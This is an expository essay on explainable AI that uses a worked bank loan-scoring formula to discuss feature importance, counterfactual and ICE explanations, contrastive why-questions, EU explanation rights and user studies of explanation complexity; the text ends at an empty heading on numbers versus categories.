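# What makes an explanation understandable to people, and whether explanations need explaining

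## What an explanation is, and what it is to understand one

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Its methods produce explanations of what a system did, such as a list of the factors that counted in a decision or a statement of what would have led to a different one. People want such explanations when a system refuses them a loan, ranks them below other job applicants or flags a tumour on their scan. Philosophers of science have argued about explanation since the 1940s and, more recently, about understanding, and XAI borrows from both debates. Even a true explanation can fail the person who receives it, because she may be unable to follow it or it may only lead her to ask for another. These failures raise the questions of what makes an explanation understandable to people and whether explanations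 themselves need explaining.

### The parts of an explanation

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, defines an explanation as an answer to a question of the form "Why is it the case that such-and-such?" What is explained is the explanandum, and what explains it is the explanans. If a window shattered because someone threw a rock at it, the shattering is the explanandum and the rock is the explanans. Räz offers this definition as a first approximation, since people also ask how things happen, and some explanations are statistical or mathematical and cite no cause. With an AI system, the explanandum may be as narrow as a single loan rejection or as broad as the model's good performance on cases it was not trained on. The explanans may draw on the inputs, the model's internal numbers or the training that produced them.

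*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) includes the explainee, the person receiving the explanation, in its definition. It defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of the explanandum, in a context and with a goal. Three of the four earlier definitions it compares are stricter, and require that the information make the explanandum understandable to its audience.

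It is better to follow Räz's definition on this point, under which a correct answer to the why-question is an explanation even if it baffles the person who asked. If an explanation had to produce understanding to count as one, "an explanation that nobody understands" would be a contradiction, and one could no longer ask what makes some explanations easier to understand than others.

The aim of giving or seeking an explanation, according to *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), is "(better) 'understanding' on the part of the explainee". A person can know that the coffee spilled without understanding why it spilled. *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, by Grimm, describes a prominent view, going back at least to Aristotle, that what this person lacks is knowledge of the cause. Other philosophers think understanding requires more than a piece of knowledge. In *Conceptualizing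 understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) collect the abilities that various authors have tied to understanding why: following an explanation, putting it in one's own words, drawing conclusions about similar cases, and answering questions about what would have happened otherwise. They recommend that XAI think of understanding in terms of such abilities, partly because researchers can test for an ability but cannot easily test for a private mental state. This approach can be useful even though they do not offer it as a definition of understanding.

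To understand something is to grasp why or how it is so, and a person shows that grasp in what they can then work out or do. An applicant who understands why she was refused can say whether having one fewer loan would have helped. Understanding differs from felt understanding, which is a person's sense of having understood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the philosopher Henk de Regt did much to establish the distinction. He argued that either can occur without the other.

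### Why an open model can still be hard to understand

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rule that the computer follows. Machine learning instead uses a human-written procedure by which the computer adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. The makers of the trained model may never have stated the rule it follows, even to themselves.

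Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, count trade secrets among the obstacles to explaining automated decisions. If a bank published its secret model, that would remove only this obstacle. Deep neural networks pass each input through many layers of simple units, and Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that scientists can know all the parameters of such a network and still not understand what goes on in it, because they cannot easily match the activity of the units to features that people recognise in the data. Beisbart and Räz also cite the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a computation epistemically opaque if it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in a reasonable time. Most of the steps in a neural network are simple multiplications and additions, but there may be millions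 of them.

How understandable a model is depends partly on its size, as well as its type. Lipton (2018) argues this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, against the common opinion that linear models (weighted sums of the inputs) are transparent and neural networks are not. His strictest test of transparency is whether a person could work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. A linear model with ten thousand inputs fails this test, and a compact neural network might do better.

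Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For a complex model, they propose using a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. This is sensible, but it gives people two things to understand, the model and the explanation, and they may be right about one and wrong about the other.

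### "Interpretable", "explainable", "understandable"

Researchers define "interpretability" and related terms inconsistently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Leue and colleagues, following an earlier survey, define it as a system's ability to provide meaning in terms a human understands. A huge neural network with a good explanation attached is not interpretable under the first definition but could well be under the second. Leue and colleagues also define understandability, comprehensibility and explainability separately, though it is hard to think of a system that would have one and lack the others. Lipton concludes that "interpretability" names several distinct ideas. Beisbart and Räz find that neither computer scientists nor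 philosophers agree on how to distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable", and propose to treat the two as one notion and explicate it through understanding.

Their proposal is the easiest to adopt, so from here on "understandable" replaces all three words. A model or an explanation is always understandable to a particular person, who can come to understand it with the knowledge and time she has. "Interpretation" keeps the narrower sense used by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, which is turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

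### A loan model to work with

It helps to have a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank scores applicants by the formula

Score = 40 + 0.5(p − 80) − (L − 3)²

where p is the percentage of past payments that the applicant made on time and L is the number of loans she already has. An applicant needs 44 points to pass. Each percentage point of punctuality is worth half a point. Three loans is the ideal number, and the model subtracts the square of the distance from three, so that two or four loans cost one point, one or five cost four, and six cost nine.

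The bank compares each new applicant with a group of past applicants. In that group, p averages 80, half the people have two loans and half have four. The payment term therefore averages zero, the loan term is −1 for everybody, and the average score is 39. A new applicant, A, has made 90 per cent of her payments on time and has five loans. Her score is 40 + 5 − 4 = 41, and the bank turns her down.

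The formula describes this model completely, and a patient applicant could read it. In this example, though, she sees only one or more explanations of her own result, as customers of real systems tend to. Three kinds of explanation are in common use. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed all three to people they interviewed about a credit decision. For that decision, they had trained a three-layer neural network on six facts about each applicant.

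#### Feature importance: +5 for payments, −3 for loans

In machine learning, a feature is an input, and a feature importance explanation gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. The numbers here come from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced. It builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are A's inputs, and the winnings are her score minus the average score, 41 − 39 = 2.

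SHAP finds the shares by starting from the average of 39 and bringing in A's inputs one at a time. Setting payments to 90 for everyone in the comparison group, while leaving their loans unchanged, raises the average to 44 (which is also the pass mark, by coincidence). Setting loans to five as well lowers it to 41, so payments have contributed +5 and loans −3. If loans are set first, the average falls from 39 to 36, then rises to 41 when payments are set, so the contributions are the same. In many models the order changes the contributions, and SHAP then averages them over all the orders.

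Order makes no difference here because the formula is a sum of separate terms, one for each input. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that for any such model the method recovers these terms exactly, so each contribution is the person's own term minus that term's average. This is 5 − 0 for payments and −4 − (−1) for loans. Their proof covers the version of SHAP used above, in which one sets an input by hand, and it holds even if the inputs are related, for example if punctual payers tend to have fewer loans.

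The numbers depend on the comparison. In his textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, Christoph Molnar warns readers to choose the reference data carefully. Sarpong and Commey list several common reference points, including an imaginary case with the average value of every input. For this bank, that would be a person with 80 per cent of payments on time and three loans, who would score 40. Compared with this person, A's loans count for −4. Both −3 and −4 are correct answers to slightly different questions.

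#### The counterfactual: four loans would have scored 44

A counterfactual explanation states a change of inputs that would have changed the result if everything else had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed it for automated decisions, give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her on £45,000.

With A's payments held at 90 per cent, her score is 45 − (L − 3)². To reach 44, she needs (L − 3)² to be at most one, which means two, three or four loans. Four is the nearest to the five she has, so her explanation is that with four loans she would have scored 44 and passed. Another true counterfactual is that she would have reached 44 with all five loans if she had paid 96 per cent of the time. Wachter and colleagues ideally prefer the smallest change that alters the outcome, but whether one loan is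 a smaller change than six percentage points depends on how one measures distance, which they leave to be decided case by case. They add that several counterfactuals will often help a person more than the single closest one.

#### The ICE curve: 41, 44, 45, 44, 41, 36

ICE stands for individual conditional expectation. The curve shows how one case's prediction changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed. To draw it for A's loans, keep p at 90 and run the model once for each number of loans:

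| Number of loans | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points subtracted | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| A's score | 41 | 44 | 45 | 44 | 41 | 36 |

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues designed these curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) for analysts, who would plot one for every case in the data and look at them all together. In his book, Molnar also calls a single curve like A's a *ceteris paribus plot*, from the Latin for "other things being equal". In an additive model, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height, so an applicant with 80 per cent of payments on time would have A's curve moved down five points.

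### Three questions to ask of an explanation

Suppose the bank writes to tell A that her five loans took three points off her score. If she replies, "Can you explain that?", she could mean at least three things.

She may want to know why the stated reason is true, such as why five loans count against anybody and why the model treats three as ideal. This is a request for a further explanation, in which the old explanans becomes the new explanandum. She might instead be asking how to read the letter. She may not know whether the three points were taken off the score she would have had with no loans, the score she would have had with one fewer, or some average she has never seen. This question is about the meaning of a sentence, number or graph she has been given, not about the model's reasons. Or she may doubt the letter and want evidence that it is true of the model, since somebody at the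 bank could have guessed the reason, or the figure could come from a simplified stand-in for the model that actually refused her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry uses a fuel gauge to separate the thing a person understands from the representation through which she understands it. The gauge is a useful comparison because a driver who sees the needle at the middle can ask three different questions: why the tank is half empty, what the needle's position means, and whether the gauge works. A drive to the coast might explain why the tank is half empty, but it isn't evidence that the gauge works.

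The slip is easier to make with explanations of AI systems, because all three requests can come in the same words and an answer to any of them sounds like more explanation. Yet each can be answered without answering the others. A might learn that borrowers with many loans have defaulted more often, and still not know what the three points are measured from. She might fully understand the −3 but have no evidence that it came from the bank's model. An auditor with access to the code could confirm the exact figure without knowing why the training data produced it. Researchers face the same problem when they test explanations on people. Xuan and colleagues note that studies commonly measure whether an explanation helps people understand the model, which does not establish whether they have understood the explanation.

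## Finding out who is asking and what they want to know

Even if the bank is sure that A is asking for its reasons, it may not know which ones she wants. "Why did you turn me down?" is about a single event, the refusal, but it has several correct answers. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, often without mentioning it.

### Why this rather than that?

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treats the alternatives as part of the question. On his account, a why-question has a topic, which is the fact to be explained, and a contrast class, which is a set of possibilities of which only the topic came true. In one of his examples, someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why Adam, and not somebody else, ate it, or why he ate the apple and not another fruit. The topic is the same in both cases, but a good answer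 to one question may be useless as an answer to the other.

Later writers call the alternative the *foil*. For A, the obvious foil is acceptance. She scored 41, she needed 44, and one loan fewer would have been enough. But suppose she knows the bank accepted her colleague B, who also has five loans and has made 96 per cent of his payments on time. B's score is 40 + 8 − 4 = 44. If A is asking why the bank turned her down and not B, the answer is her payment record alone, because she and B have the same number of loans.

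This does not contradict the feature importance explanation, in which payments counted +5 in A's favour and loans −3 against her. Those numbers compare A with the average past applicant, who pays less punctually than she does, while she is asking about a comparison with B, who pays more punctually. If the bank answered her with those numbers, she would reasonably but wrongly conclude that her loans had made the difference.

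If A had three loans last year and the bank accepted her with 45 points, she may want to know what has changed, and the answer is that she has two more loans. If she had hoped for a smaller loan instead of a refusal, the formula can't explain why she wasn't offered one, because it only produces a score. She is asking why someone at the bank decided to refuse people who score below 44.

Van Fraassen's why-questions also include a relevance relation, which determines what kind of thing counts as an answer. "You have five loans" may satisfy A if she wants the inputs that led to her score. If she wants to know what justifies the bank in counting her loans against her, she needs something like the repayment history of earlier borrowers. Van Fraassen also noticed that a why-question can rest on a mistake. Suppose A asks why the bank refused her when it accepts other people with exactly the same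 record. The model gives the same score to anyone with the same two figures, so the right reply is to tell her that the bank doesn't accept those people either, rather than to look for a reason.

Knowing the foil can make the explainer's job easier. *Explainable AI* (2017) credits the philosopher Peter Lipton with the point that an explainer need only understand the difference between the two cases, not every cause of either. A clerk who knows how the bank scores payments could explain why it preferred B without knowing how it scores loans. But the clerk first has to ask or guess what A is comparing herself with.

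According to *Explainable AI*, most philosophers and psychologists in the field hold that all why-questions are contrastive. That is hard to refute, since one can add "rather than not" to any question. Someone who has to give an explanation needs only the weaker claim that people often have a particular foil in mind.

### What people expect of an explanation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, did much to bring this idea into XAI. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, although the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay person. His survey, which appeared in a journal in 2019, drew on more than 250 publications from the social sciences. It concentrated on everyday explanations, which tell someone why a particular thing happened,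 and it had four main findings:

- Explanations are contrastive, in the sense just described.
- They are selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they pick one or two causes out of a great many.
- Causes explain better than probabilities do. A statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless a cause comes with it.
- Explanations are social. The explainer fits them to what she believes the other person already believes.

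The evidence for these claims is uneven. The claim about contrast comes largely from philosophers' analysis of what why-questions mean, although psychologists have taken it up. The claim about selection has more experimental support. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1982) had participants read about a man who died in a road accident on his way home and then complete the thought "if only...". Participants changed his route far more often if he had taken an unusual one, and his departure time more often if he had left at an unusual hour. People seem to look for causes among the things that strike them as abnormal. A may likewise fix on whatever seems odd about her application, even if it lowered her score only slightly.

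The idea that people fit explanations to what the listener already knows has roots in Paul Grice's philosophy of conversation, and psychologists have tested it. Ben Slugoski and colleagues (1993) asked participants to explain a young man's crime to someone else. Participants talked more about his circumstances when they thought the listener already knew about his personality, and vice versa.

Miller was most tentative about probabilities, which he said "probably don't matter". Experiments show that people don't always prefer the most likely explanation. Tania Lombrozo (2007) asked people to diagnose imaginary aliens, and they often preferred one disease to two even when having two was more likely. The point about statistics rests more on persuasive examples than on experiments. If the bank tells A that most applicants with five loans fail, she will still want to know why. But this finding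 is about what explains an event. People may want a probability for other purposes, such as deciding whether to rely on a prediction.

These experiments were about accidents, crimes and illnesses, so they can't show that the same habits make explanations of AI systems work better. Counterfactual explanations are a natural test. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) presents them as embodying Miller's principles, mainly because they are contrastive. Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether people were over the drink-driving limit. Those who saw counterfactual explanations predicted better than those who saw none, but no better than those who saw plain causal ones. They were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more.

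Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested two kinds of contrastive explanation in a simulated system that advised people on managing diabetes. Rule-based explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Neither kind improved people's decisions, and both seemed to persuade them to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

So contrast does not improve an explanation for every purpose. A counterfactual also has a built-in foil. It tells A what would have led to acceptance, which does not answer her question if she was asking about B.

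### Matching the explanation to the question

Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, assembled a list of questions that users ask of AI systems, the XAI Question Bank. They developed it through interviews with 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM. The bank sorts questions by type, and each type calls for a different kind of answer. Most of the types have a version that A could ask:

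| Type of question | A's version | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did I score 41? | Feature importance: +5 for payments and −3 for loans, compared with the average past applicant |
| How to be that | What would have got me through? | A counterfactual: four loans, or 96 per cent of payments on time |
| How to still be this | Which changes would have made no difference? | A range: with one loan, or with none, she would still have failed |
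| What if | What happens if I take out a sixth loan? | The ICE curve: her score drops to 36 |
| How | How do you score people in general? | The formula, or a description of it |
| Performance | How often is the score wrong? | Error rates from past cases |
| Input | Where did you get the number of my loans? | A record of the data and its source |

The questions in the last two rows are easy to neglect because feature importance, counterfactuals and ICE curves can't answer them. A bank with a tool that produces one kind of explanation may be tempted to give that explanation whatever the customer asks.

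Liao and her colleagues interviewed designers about what users want to know, so the question bank is a good checklist but no substitute for asking the users themselves.

### Who is asking

Two people can ask the same question and need different answers. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, propose that anyone designing an explanation decide who needs it, then what needs explaining, then how to deliver it. They distinguish four groups: developers, who build and repair the model; operators, such as doctors and bankers, who use its output in their work; validators, such as auditors, who check it for fairness and compliance; and subjects, the people it affects. These groups differ in their goals and knowledge. An operator typically knows the domain well and the technology poorly, while the reverse is true of a developer.

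A is a subject. According to Dhar and colleagues, subjects want to understand a decision, contest it or find grounds to trust it, and they need plain language or counterfactuals that connect the decision to their own lives. Suppose A has paid off one of her five loans, but the bank's records still show all five. If the bank tells her that it counted five loans and that four would have changed the decision, she can spot the error and win her case without knowing how the model treats anyone else.

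A developer checking the bank's formula might hardly care about A. They would want to know why an applicant with one loan loses as many points as an applicant with five, and whether that reflects real risk or a quirk of the data. To find out, they would look at curves for many applicants, the training examples and, in a neural network, the parts inside the model.

An auditor also needs many cases, but for another reason. Even if every letter the bank sends is accurate, the number of loans could still be a stand-in for age or ethnic origin, and no single letter would reveal that. The auditor has to compare results across groups of applicants, and needs documents that show what the bank tested and who approved it.

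For the clinician, Dhar and colleagues imagine a hospital model that estimates the risk of a patient with chronic heart failure being readmitted within 30 days. The clinician has little time and must decide whether to intervene. Dhar and colleagues choose SHAP, the method behind A's +5 and −3, and suggest showing the values in a bar chart with the largest at the top.

The choice is questionable, because their own table of methods assigns SHAP to developers and validators, and counterfactuals to operators. They reply, in effect, that good presentation will make up for the mismatch. A bar chart is quick to read, but if the longest bars are the patient's age and previous hospital stays, the clinician can't do anything about either. A counterfactual could be just as unhelpful. "With two fewer previous stays, the patient would have counted as low risk" may be true of the model, but it doesn't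 suggest a treatment. The clinician probably needs to know whether the model has missed something obvious at the bedside, and how often its warnings are right.

Dhar and colleagues offer these matches as starting points, and illustrate them with a thought experiment, not a trial. They warn that one person may belong to several groups, and that people within a group differ. A senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor are both operators, but may not have the same patience for a chart. Dhar and colleagues add that if the hospital chooses to serve the clinician, the patient may get no explanation.

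### What European law requires

A company can't always choose who gets an explanation. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. It was unclear what counted as meaningful until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract after a credit agency's automated assessment rated her a poor risk. When she asked the agency to explain, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court then appointed an expert, who thought the agency should give her much more: the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to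 her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union first considered the word "meaningful". In some language versions of the law, the equivalent word suggests that the information should be useful or relevant, and in others that it should be important. The English and German words can also mean that it is easy to understand. The judges decided that these senses complement one another. They then found that people like CK have "a genuine right to an explanation", which must cover the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. They reasoned from the purpose of the right, since people need to understand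 the reasons for a decision in order to contest it.

The company can't meet this standard by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't plead that its system is too complicated to explain. It must at least let the person understand which of her data it used and how. For credit scoring, the judges suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and the bank could probably meet the standard by telling A what her score would have been with four loans or with a better payment record.

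The judgment does not ban formulas, but a company that sends only a complex formula has not explained its decision. The bank's formula is short, and many applicants could follow it if it came with a worked example.

CK also had reason to doubt what the agency told her, but the judges did not adopt the expert's list. If a company believes the information it has to provide contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The person might therefore receive a simple explanation while somebody else examines the evidence for it.

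The GDPR right covers decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, covering decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the final decision. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people seriously affected by such a decision have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

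*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, argues that "meaningful" should have the same sense here as in CK's case. This is plausible, since the two laws share the word and much of their purpose. BEUC would also like the explanation to be full enough for people to recognise a breach of the AI Act and complain about it. That would require much more than the "main elements" of one decision, and BEUC itself wants official guidelines to settle the matter.

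It is doubtful whether A could use Article 86 today. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed much of the AI Act, but did not amend Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date did not change either, so the article has formally applied since August.

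However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes, but the rules that classify them as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. For systems already in use before that date, the amended Act binds companies only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means A has no claim under Article 86 against a bank that already uses its model, and may not have one later. Until a court or the Commission clarifies the point, she would do better to rely on the GDPR.

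### An official standard without legal force

In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The principles are voluntary. The first requires a system to give evidence or reasons for its outputs. The second, called "meaningful", requires that the intended audience can understand the explanation. The third requires the explanation to reflect correctly how the system reached its output. The fourth requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough.

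NIST uses "meaningful" more narrowly than the European court does, to cover intelligibility but not correctness, which falls under the third principle. NIST also accepts that an explanation may be meaningful to a developer but not to a customer, and that what a person finds meaningful can change as they gain experience with a system. A bank following the second principle would therefore have to test its letters on applicants rather than rely on its own engineers' approval.

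## Choosing the length, terms and form

Before the bank can test its letters on applicants, the writer must decide how much to include, which terms to use, and whether to send sentences, figures or a chart. Computer scientists have proposed criteria for these choices and tested some of them on thousands of people. Several of the results surprised the researchers.

### Can a reader work through it?

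Lipton's strictest test of transparency is *simulatability*, which requires that a person be able to work through every calculation in the whole model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds two other criteria. A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the procedure that trained it. For example, one can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks.

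The bank's formula is both simulatable and decomposable. A can work out her 41 points with a pencil, and half a point per percentage point is easy to interpret. Other models have only one of these properties. If the two inputs were anonymous scores bought from a marketing firm, A could still do the arithmetic, but she wouldn't know what she was adding up. If the formula were a very long sum of familiar facts, she would understand each term but couldn't realistically work out the total by hand. Algorithmic transparency might help a developer who has to retrain the model every year, but it does little for A.

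A part of a model can also seem to make sense and still mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably vulnerable people get vaccinated more often, so a model that leaves out vulnerability can make vaccination seem to raise the risk.

### What counts as one item

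An explanation's difficulty also depends on the reader. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses the idea of a *cognitive chunk*, a group of items that a reader handles as one unit. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but an item can be a chunk. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

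Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the difficulty of an explanation depends on what its chunks are, how many there are, whether they have a structure such as a hierarchy, how they combine, and whether any of them involves uncertainty.

How chunks combine can matter even in a very short explanation. In the bank's formula, the score is *monotone* in payments, meaning that a better payment record always raises it, but it is not monotone in loans. Someone who assumes that fewer loans are always better would wrongly expect A to pass with one loan.

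Expertise changes what counts as a chunk. A clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, while a layperson sees two unrelated diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect experts to sometimes prefer a larger model if it confirms facts they know. They also expect someone deciding at a bedside to need a quicker explanation than a scientist with days to spare. They offered all this as hypotheses that researchers could test on people with simple, controlled tasks.

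### Two ways of being simple

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argues that there is more than one kind of simplicity, so the bank can't treat it as a single property to increase or reduce. He compares linear models with decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Both have a reputation for being easy to understand, but people understand them in different ways. In a linear model, a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. A tree's behaviour in one region gives no information about the next, and you have to see how the questions divide up the cases. The only functions that both kinds of model can represent are those that give everybody the same answer.

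The bank's model isn't linear, because of the squared term, but one can still understand it through its formula, one term at a time. One can also divide up the cases, as in a tree:

| Number of loans | Payments on time needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 3 | 88 per cent |
| 2 or 4 | 90 per cent |
| 1 or 5 | 96 per cent |
| None, or 6 or more | No record is good enough |

This table leads to the same acceptances and refusals as the formula. A can find her row and see what she needs without doing any arithmetic. But the table doesn't show her that she missed by three points, or show a developer that the penalty for loans grows with the square of the distance from three.

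Räz lists four things that make a model harder to grasp: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. These don't form a single scale. A small decision tree may contain interactions that would be hard to follow in a formula, yet still be readable because each step is a yes-or-no question. Räz argues from the mathematics of the models and does not test the argument on readers.

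### What length and new terms cost

Narayanan and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw facts about an alien, a recommendation, and a list of rules that supposedly explained it, and had to say whether the recommendation agreed with the rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, varying the number of lines from two to ten, the number of terms in each line's conclusion, the number of new chunks from one to five, and how often the same condition came up. They recruited 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 452 who got enough practice questions right.

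Most of the same team then ran a larger version. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, added two tasks: choosing a recommendation that fitted the rules, and saying whether a change to one fact would change the verdict on a recommendation. This time 900 people took part and the researchers kept 367. The table shows how many seconds each change added to people's answers, first for meals and then for medicines:

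| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new chunk | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

Lage and colleagues summarize their results as showing that going from one new chunk to five, the full range tested, added about 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 10. The difference is less certain than this summary suggests, because in the earlier experiment eight more lines added 26 to 30 seconds and four more chunks added 18 to 34. Still, one new chunk added more time than one new line in both experiments. Repetition had little effect, which is useful to know because designers of rule-based explanations have worked hard to avoid it.

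None of these changes had a statistically reliable effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiment. In the earlier experiment, extra lines made people slightly less accurate with the medicines. Extra chunks made them slightly more accurate, perhaps because the harder task forced them to concentrate.

This is weak evidence that a difficult explanation only slows people down. The researchers told people to put accuracy before speed, and they excluded those who failed the practice questions, more than half of the total in 2019. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower. An applicant who reads the bank's letter in a hurry may not spend the extra 20 seconds either.

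The most surprising result was that people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules didn't define new terms. Both papers had predicted that definitions would save time. In one set of rules, for example, an alien who was "checking the news or coughing" counted as "windy". The *explicit* version of such rules defined the new term on a separate line and used it in later lines. The *implicit* version used the full phrase wherever it applied.

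Lage and colleagues suggest that a definition makes the reader consult two lines instead of one and may make the rules harder to scan. The materials probably exaggerated the effect. Each defined term came up only twice in the 2019 rules, so a definition saved little reading, and "windy" is an unhelpful name for a cough. A definition might well help if the term came up ten times, or if readers already knew it, as a cardiologist knows "heart failure".

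The bank's letter to A will use each idea only once, so it should probably leave out definitions. The bank could write that she has two more loans than the model's ideal number, and that this took four points off her score. That would be better than defining a "borrowing balance index" as the square of the difference between her number of loans and three, and telling her that hers is 4.

### Showing people the workings

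The bank's staff could see the formula beside every score. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in all, on whether information like this helps people use a model better. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the researchers gave four groups a model with either two inputs or eight, and either showed or hid its calculation. A fifth group had no model. For ordinary flats the two models gave the same rounded predictions, so the groups with a model differed only in what they saw of it.

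The smaller model was this:

Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

People who saw this short formula predicted the model's outputs better than any other group. Those who saw the longer, eight-input formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it better. On ordinary flats, those who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than those who had the eight-input model with its workings hidden. Following it would have helped them, because the model's estimates were better than theirs.

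The researchers also tested whether people would catch a large mistake. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. People who could see a calculation corrected this price less than people who could not. The difference was small, about $37,000 based on the published statistics, and whether people could see a calculation accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in corrections.

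The study also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-input model priced at $1.19 million. The groups did not differ reliably in how far they moved from the model's price, but people who saw a calculation ended up further from the sale price.

The later experiments help to explain this. The second had 750 participants, used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, and had much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its calculation were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the calculation again corrected the model less if they had no warning, but did about as well as the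 others if they had one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the problem to information overload, arguing that people who are busy with the coefficients don't notice that the flat is odd. This fits the results, although the experiments did not track what people looked at.

The bank may still have good reason to show its staff the formula. The researchers found the weakness about bathrooms by reading the formula, and they say a black box would have made this much harder. But searching a model for weaknesses is a different job from judging individual cases. For people who judge cases, the researchers suggest hiding the calculation until someone asks for it, warning about unusual cases, and having people make their own estimate first. A's case would merit a warning because she has five loans and nobody in the bank's comparison group does.

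### Numbers or categories

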